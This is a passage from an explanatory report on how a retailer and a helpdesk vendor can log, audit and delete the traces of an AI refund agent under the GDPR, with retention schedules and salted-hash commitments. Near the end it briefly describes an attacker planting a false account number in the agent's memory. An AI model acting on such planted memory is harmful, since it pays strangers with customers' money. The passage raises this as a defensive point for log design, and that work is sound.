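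The salt prevents the retailer from guessing the hidden field. Without it, if the field were a version number between 1 and 1,000, the retailer could hash all 1,000 possibilities and see which one matched. A random salt of 16 bytes has 2¹²⁸ possible values, too many to try. Halo-record, which replaces tool arguments with hashes, would need the same protection for short values such as account numbers.

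Zero-knowledge proofs can also prove a statement about a hidden value without revealing the value. The vendor could prove that its fraud threshold was above €1,800, which would show that the filter had let the refund through as designed. Proving that a particular language model produced an output is much harder. In 2024, a method called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to produce such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. The method also requires the model's weights, so the model provider would have to produce the proof.

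| Method | What the retailer could learn about the refund | Question left unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | The email, the old message and the instruction to pay 4471 | Why: a blacked-out line may have told the agent to reuse old details |
| Tiers of access | The actions; its investigator also learns the prompt | Why, for the support staff who have to prevent the next mistake |
| Independent examiner | Whether the prompt edit caused the payment | What is missing: the vendor may not have given the examiner every record |
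| Escrow | The exact prompt and code in use that day | Why: nobody can rerun the decision if the model provider has retired the model |
| Proof of a chosen fact | That the recorded prompt contained the line about payment details | What did the agent see: another hidden line may have qualified that one |

For a single €1,800 refund, a redacted trace with salted hashes is probably the best choice, because it costs little and the retailer can still use the other methods later. If the retailer finds that the account number came from the old message but can't tell why the agent used it, it can ask the vendor to reveal the lines of the prompt that deal with payment details. Paying for an examiner becomes worthwhile if the vendor refuses, or if other shoppers start asking where their money went.

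## Data protection limits on agent logs

Even a vendor with no secrets to protect couldn't keep the full trace of the €1,800 refund for ever, because it contains personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. It limits why companies may keep such data, how much they may keep and for how long. It also requires them to show that they handled the data properly, which is hard to do without logs.

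### Whose data the trace contains

An ordinary payment log contains an amount, an account and a time. The agent's trace also contains the shopper's whole email, the earlier messages in the thread and everything the order lookup returned. If she mentioned that she was returning the camera because she was going into hospital, the trace includes health data, which the GDPR protects more strictly. The trace also includes bank details for the account ending in 4471, which belongs to someone else who may know nothing about the purchase.

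The reasoning trace may also contain the model's inferences about a customer, such as "customer seems confused, possibly elderly". The Court of Justice held in *Nowak* (2017) that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data. The same reasoning probably applies to a model's comments on a customer, even when they are wrong.

The retailer's employees also appear in the trace, which may show what they asked the agent, which refunds they approved and how many seconds they took. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidelines from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), describes such logs as both a safeguard and a threat. The logs deter abuse and let an auditor trace each action, but together the logs of an agent's components can form a detailed profile of an employee. AEPD separates the risk that a log leaks from effects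 that are certain, such as the effect on a person of having everything they do recorded. Good security reduces the risk of a leak but not the effect of being recorded.

If the retailer keeps the log to investigate wrong payments, using it to rank staff by approvals per hour is a new purpose that needs its own justification. In Germany, a works council must agree before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff. AEPD recommends recording only what traceability and security require, replacing names with pseudonyms and setting an expiry date. A reviewer would then see that `staff-08` approved a refund, and would need a reason to look up that person's name.

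A component that serves several agents collects even more data. If a company's refund agent and hiring agent use the same model, the model's log could hold shoppers' complaints next to applicants' CVs. AEPD therefore recommends that shared components store only the origin and type of each request, while each application keeps the content under its own rules. This supports zero data retention at the model provider, even though zero retention removes an outside copy of the prompt.

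### Controllers and processors

Most GDPR duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and follows its instructions. The AEPD suggests first working out what the relationship between two companies would be without the agent, then checking whether the agent sends data anywhere new.

| Company | Likely role in the camera refund | What could change it |
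|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Controller, because it decided to give refunds and to use an agent for them | Little; hiring a vendor doesn't transfer the role |
| Helpdesk company | Processor | Using the logs for its own purposes |
| Model provider | Sub-processor, which needs the retailer's authorisation | Keeping prompts for its own purposes |
| Payment service | Controller of its own payment records, which financial law requires | Extra services it runs on the retailer's instructions |

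These roles give the retailer a way to get part of the trace that trade secret law and the Data Act don't. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the contract must require the helpdesk company to help the retailer answer people's requests about their data, to allow audits, and to return or delete the data when the service ends. The retailer can therefore demand the shopper's part of the trace while it is still the helpdesk company's customer. Its claim to the standing prompt is weaker because the prompt isn't about the shopper.

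If the helpdesk company uses refund traces to train a model that it sells to every retailer, it has chosen its own purpose and is a controller for that use under Article 28. It must have a legal basis, inform the shopper and answer her requests directly. The retailer also needs a legal basis for letting the company use the shopper's data this way. Using the trace to repair this retailer's agent, however, is part of the service. Improving a fraud filter for all customers falls between these two cases, so the contract should specify whether the company may use the trace for that.

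Regulators have started to act on such reuse. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, reports that several technology companies had planned to train models on private messages their agents could read. The companies have now promised not to, and the regulator considers such training a breach of the GDPR. The statement is about personal email and messaging accounts, so it doesn't settle what a helpdesk company may do with shoppers' complaints. But it also notes that people who write to someone with an agent probably don't know the agent is there, and the owner of account 4471 is in much the same position.

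### Applying the GDPR to the refund log

The retailer needs a legal basis for keeping the log as well as for paying the refund. Consent would be a poor choice, because a shopper could withdraw it and the retailer would lose the evidence. For most fields the retailer would rely on its legitimate interest in finding errors and fraud. It would have to show that the log is necessary and that the shopper's interests don't outweigh its own. Health data needs a further exception, so the retailer should try to filter out the remark about the hospital before the agent reads it.

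Under purpose limitation, the retailer has to specify what the log is for and generally can't use it for a purpose incompatible with that one. "Improving our services" would be too vague for an engineer to know whether she may open a trace.

Showing the model less data removes much of the apparent conflict between data minimisation and the advice to record everything the model saw. AEPD gives the example of checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list. An agent could ask the organiser about that one name instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, the order lookup could return one order instead of the shopper's history, and the payment service could offer a "refund to original account" command that needs no account number. The log would then be both complete and short. This design would also have prevented the mistake in the camera refund.

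The GDPR also gives people a right to have inaccurate data corrected. A log entry showing that the agent mistook 4471 for the shopper's account is an accurate record of an error, so the retailer should leave it unchanged and add a correction after it. But the retailer has to correct or delete a false note in the agent's memory, because the agent would use it again.

The GDPR sets no fixed storage period. The retailer must choose a period that its purposes justify, and tell people either the period or the criteria for setting it. It must also protect the log, which is an attractive target because an agent's traces might contain many passwords. The intruders who used stolen Drift tokens searched the data they copied for passwords.

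If the shopper asks for her data, the retailer normally has one month to reply. In *Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer asked who had looked at his records. The Court of Justice held that he was entitled to the dates and purposes of those searches, but not normally to the names of employees acting on the bank's instructions. An agent has no privacy to protect, so the retailer could tell the shopper that an agent opened her order at 14:02, but would have to withhold the stranger's bank details. Few shoppers will ask within 72 hours, so a retailer whose platform automatically exports only the last 72 hours of data needs another way to find the rest.

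### Duties that need records

A retailer that deleted every trace as soon as the payment cleared would serve storage limitation but struggle to demonstrate compliance, which Article 5 also requires of the controller. It couldn't show which data the agent used or which companies received it, and it couldn't give the explanation of an automated decision that the Court required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The AEPD's recommended safeguards accordingly include logs of the data an agent processed, the sources it opened and the services it called.

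Records can also affect who is liable for a loss. Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation, and unlike the Product Liability Directive it covers purely financial loss. The shopper might argue that the retailer lost her €1,800 by processing an inaccurate account number. She would have to prove the breach, the loss and the link between them. To escape liability, the retailer would then have to prove that it was in no way responsible, which would be hard with an empty log.

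### When a company may refuse to erase

Under Article 17, the shopper can ask the retailer to erase her data if, for example, the retailer no longer needs it. The two exceptions that matter most for agent logs allow a company to keep data that EU or national law requires it to process, and data it needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims.

Both exceptions cover only the data that is necessary. Suppose the retailer has repaid the shopper and is claiming the €1,800 from the helpdesk company when she asks for erasure. German tax law requires the retailer to keep the accounting record, and the retailer can keep the account numbers, the tool calls and the relevant messages for its claim. It should delete the remark about the hospital, because the dispute doesn't depend on it. If the owner of account 4471 asks for erasure, the retailer can refuse for as long as it is trying to get the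 money back.

The shopper may instead want the retailer to keep her data. Article 18 lets her request this when the retailer no longer needs the data but she needs it for a claim. The retailer must then store the data and do almost nothing else with it. Any system that automatically deletes an agent's logs therefore needs a way to stop deletion for one person.

Article 26(6) of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months "unless provided otherwise" in other law, particularly data protection law. The six-month minimum is better read as a legal duty that justifies refusing erasure, while the GDPR still governs what goes into the log, who may read it and when it must be deleted afterwards. If the GDPR could shorten the period whenever a deployer no longer needed a log, little of the minimum would remain. The refund agent probably isn't high-risk, so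 the retailer can't rely on the AI Act and has to justify its own retention period.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court order can override a deletion policy. In 2025, OpenAI normally erased ChatGPT conversations from its systems within 30 days after users deleted them. The *New York Times* and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement in New York, argued that it was destroying evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even where a user had requested deletion or a privacy law might require it.

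The order covered the consumer versions of ChatGPT and ordinary use of OpenAI's API. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, the education version or customers with zero data retention. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld it on 26 June. On 9 October, Wang approved an agreement that ended the general duty to preserve conversations from after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers had flagged. In November she ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order on 5 January 2026.

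For four and a half months, data that people deleted was kept for a lawsuit that had nothing to do with most of them. The same could happen to the shopper's email if the helpdesk company were American and somebody sued it.

A US court order to keep records is also hard to reconcile with the GDPR. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US order doesn't qualify by itself. The exception for legal claims might justify keeping relevant records, but it would be hard to use it to justify keeping every user's conversations. A company subject to both the order and the GDPR has to ask the court to narrow the order. The retailer can reduce its exposure beforehand by making sure the vendor holds little data.

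### Erasing from an append-only log

Deleting one record from a hash chain breaks the check on the records that follow. If that record contains a shopper's email, the retailer seems forced to choose between honoring her right to erasure and keeping the log intact.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, addressed this problem in guidelines on blockchains. It released a version for consultation in April 2025 (EDPB, 2026). Under the guidelines, technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR. They advise companies to keep personal data off the chain and store only something like a proof that the data existed. Encrypting or hashing personal data before storing it on the chain isn't enough, because it normally remains personal data.

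A plain hash gives particularly weak protection when someone can guess the record. A German account number in international format consists of a country code, two check digits, an eight-digit bank code and a ten-digit account number. Someone who knows the bank has at most 10¹⁰ numbers to try, because the check digits follow from the rest. A graphics card that computes a billion hashes a second would try them all in ten seconds. Trying 3,000 bank codes as well would take a little over eight hours. Hashing only the last four digits would leave 10,000 possibilities, which a laptop could test almost instantly.

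Salting the hash prevents this. The vendor puts only the salted hash, called a commitment, in the permanent log and keeps the record and its salt in an ordinary database:

```
Permanent log    14:02:10  refund.create  commitment 5d9e...
Ordinary store   account ...4471, email, tool result, salt 8f21...
                 delete on 13 December 2026
```

While both parts exist, a reviewer can recompute `5d9e` and confirm that nobody has edited the record. On 13 December, the vendor deletes the lower part. The hash chain still verifies, because it covers the commitment, not the email. Anyone testing a guess at the account number must now also guess the salt.

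Deleting the salt doesn't protect the hashed data if a copy of the salt survives in a backup or in a file the vendor sent to the retailer. The fingerprints a vendor might use to store repeated text only once have the same weakness as plain hashes. If the vendor deletes a short message but keeps its unsalted fingerprint, anyone with access to the fingerprint can check whether a guess at the message's wording is correct.

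Keeping the content outside the log also helps limit who can see it when the log is public or shared. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that registering a conversation could expose it to many more people than took part in it. They want future specifications to allow entries that contain only a hash, with the conversation stored elsewhere, and would treat tool call results the same way.

Another option, called crypto-shredding, is to keep each record in the log in encrypted form and destroy the key when the retention period ends. This is convenient when records are spread across many backups, since deleting the key makes every copy unreadable. But the encrypted records still exist, and someone may have kept the key or may later find a flaw in the encryption. Deleting the content itself is safer where possible.

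Each key also has to cover only the data the company wants to erase. In Agent Flight Recorder, destroying the key for the shopper's refund would not make the record unreadable while the key for its batch still existed, because anyone with the batch key could recompute the refund's key. Destroying the batch key would also erase the other 99 events in the batch. A system meant to honour individual erasure requests needs an independent random key for each person or run.

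If the retailer locks a whole trace in write-once storage for eight years because one accounting entry must last that long, it cannot delete the other parts that are due for deletion sooner. It should lock each part only until that part's deletion date.

### Whether the remainder is personal data

After the content is deleted, the permanent log still contains a time, an action and a commitment. Whether these are personal data depends partly on who is looking at them, as the Court of Justice explained in *EDPS v SRB* (4 September 2025).

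The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that handles failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which didn't have the list linking codes to names. Several people complained that nobody had told them Deloitte would receive their comments. The Court held that pseudonymised data isn't automatically personal data for everyone. The comments remained personal data for the agency, which could identify the people who wrote them. They were personal data for Deloitte only if it had a means of identifying those people that it was reasonably likely to use. The agency's duty to tell people about recipients depended on its own position when it collected the comments, not on Deloitte's.

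In the refund case, a transparency service that receives only `5d9e` and a time probably can't identify the shopper, so the entry may not be personal data for the service. It is still personal data for the retailer, whose accounts show who received a refund of €1,800 that afternoon, and will remain so until those accounts are deleted too. The retailer should also mention the service, or at least services of this kind, in its privacy notice, even if the service never learns the shopper's name.

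Companies should be cautious about calling the remaining data anonymous. According to Europrivacy, a certification scheme that relayed the Board's announcement, draft guidelines open for comment until 30 October 2026 treat data as safely anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer something about the person. An entry for €1,800 at 14:02:10 fails at least the first of these tests, while a monthly count of refunds would probably pass all three.

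### Proposed amendments and guidance on agents

The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR's definition of personal data in companies' favour. Information would no longer be personal data for a company that can't reasonably identify the person. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) dates the proposal to November 2025. It came in the same package as the changes to the AI Act and hasn't become law. The member states agreed their position in October, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). They would keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

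Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, argues that the member states' text would weaken data protection and open personal data to AI training. Another of the Commission's proposals may matter more to the shopper, because it would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that a patient could demand his dental records in order to sue the dentist. But a retailer might use the proposed rule to resist a shopper who wanted the trace for a lawsuit.

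There is still little data protection guidance written for AI agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has covered agentic AI in its technology monitoring, and the European Data Protection Board seems to have published nothing specific to agents. The Spanish guidelines are far more detailed than the Supervisor's coverage.

In the UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agents in January 2026. It says organisations are responsible for the agents they use and warns against defining purposes so broadly that an agent could do anything with people's data. Inside Privacy notes that the report isn't formal guidance. The ICO opened a six-week call for evidence in October. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's director of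 technology regulation as saying that autonomy doesn't excuse poor compliance. The questions in the call cover tamper-evident logs and identifiers for agents, according to *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20* (Rijo, 2026). The answers will feed into a statutory code, so British companies may eventually get firmer rules on what to log.

### A retention schedule for the refund agent

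Since no rule gives the retailer one number, it can set a different period for each kind of record. The following schedule assumes a German retailer and a refund on 14 September 2026:

| Layer | Contents | Delete after | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full content | Model inputs, retrieved text, tool results, reasoning trace, salts | 13 December 2026 (90 days) | Time to receive and investigate a complaint |
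| Action records | Pseudonyms for the shopper and staff; time, amount, tools, versions, rule applied; whether the account matched the original payment; commitment to the full content | 31 December 2029 | Ordinary limitation period of three years from the end of the year |
| Accounting record | Amount, date, recipient | 31 December 2034 | Tax law: eight years from the end of the year |
| Statistics | Monthly counts of refunds and errors | No fixed date | Not personal data, if truly anonymous |

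The retailer chooses the 90-day period and should base it on its own figures. If 98% of complaints about refunds arrive within 60 days, 90 days leaves a month to investigate the latest of these. The retailer may have to keep the shopper's original email longer, because German law requires businesses to keep commercial correspondence for six years, which probably includes a message about returning a camera. It can keep the email in its mail archive without also keeping the copies that the vendor's software sent to the model.

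The table that links pseudonyms to names should be in a separate system that few people can open. Otherwise `staff-08` is only a nickname.

An incident has to suspend the scheduled deletion of relevant records. Suppose the shopper complains on 21 September, a week after the refund, and the retailer places a hold on those records at the retailer, the vendor and the vendor's suppliers. The retailer can see from the version records that the prompt changed, but it doesn't yet know that the edit at 13:40 caused the problem. At 40,000 runs a month, the agent has completed about 9,300 runs since the edit. Holding the records of every run would preserve thousands of emails from people whose refunds went through correctly.

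The action records allow a narrower hold. Each one shows whether the receiving account matched the original payment, without containing an account number. If 60 of the 9,300 refunds didn't match, the retailer can hold the full content of those 60, perhaps with a small sample of the others for comparison. A named employee should record the reason for the hold, review the hold every six months so that it doesn't become permanent, and restart deletion when the dispute ends.

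When an agent saves a note to memory, the record of where the note came from should last as long as the note does, plus 90 days. Otherwise, an attacker could plant a false account number in the refund agent's note about a shopper's account, wait for the source record to expire and then use the number.

### Objections from investigators and privacy advocates

Investigators can fairly object that nobody knows in advance which records will matter. Pustozerova and colleagues want the full context and the reasoning trace, and say it is unclear how much activity before and after an attack a company should log. They acknowledge that researchers haven't examined the conflict with data minimisation in depth. Under the schedule above, if no hold was placed, a reviewer who opens the case in January 2027 would see which prompt was running, that the money went to an unfamiliar account and that no one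 approved the payment, but she couldn't read the message that misled the agent. That loss seems acceptable for most refunds. It would be much harder to accept for a hiring agent, because discrimination may take a year to show up in the figures.

Investigators might also suspect a vendor of using privacy as a pretext for deleting embarrassing evidence. A published retention schedule makes that pretext harder to use, because the vendor would have to explain why a trace was deleted after 20 days instead of the scheduled 90. The vendor should also log the date of each deletion and the rule that triggered it. The cryptographic commitment that remains in the permanent log proves that the deleted trace existed.

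A company can also store evidence without showing it to everyone. Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish what a company has to log from what it discloses in an incident report, and suggest that reports use broad categories instead of narrative. They point to aviation, where EU law combines compulsory incident reporting with the removal of identifying details. The retailer could similarly let an investigator read the shopper's email while publishing only that an agent had paid an outdated account.

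Privacy advocates can reply that access rules fail, and that a court can quickly extend a short retention period, as the ChatGPT order shows. A company can't leak or surrender data it never stored. Advocates can add that three years of pseudonymous records still let the retailer reconstruct a shopper's habits or an employee's working day, because the retailer has the key.

These are good reasons to keep fewer copies. The model provider doesn't need the shopper's email after answering the request, and the vendor doesn't need it in five monitoring tools. Kuehlewind and Birkholz also suggest giving each outside service a different identifier for the same agent or user, so that services can't combine their records. But deleting everything would protect the retailer and the vendor at least as much as the shopper, who would have lost €1,800 and would have to rely on their account of how it happened.

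Neither side has much evidence about how long full traces remain useful, but the retailer can collect some. Each time a reviewer opens a trace, the system can record the trace's age and whether the reviewer found the answer in it. If two years pass and no reviewer has needed a trace older than 45 days, the retailer should shorten the 90-day retention period. If reviewers repeatedly find that the message they needed had recently expired, the retailer has the justification the GDPR requires for keeping traces longer.
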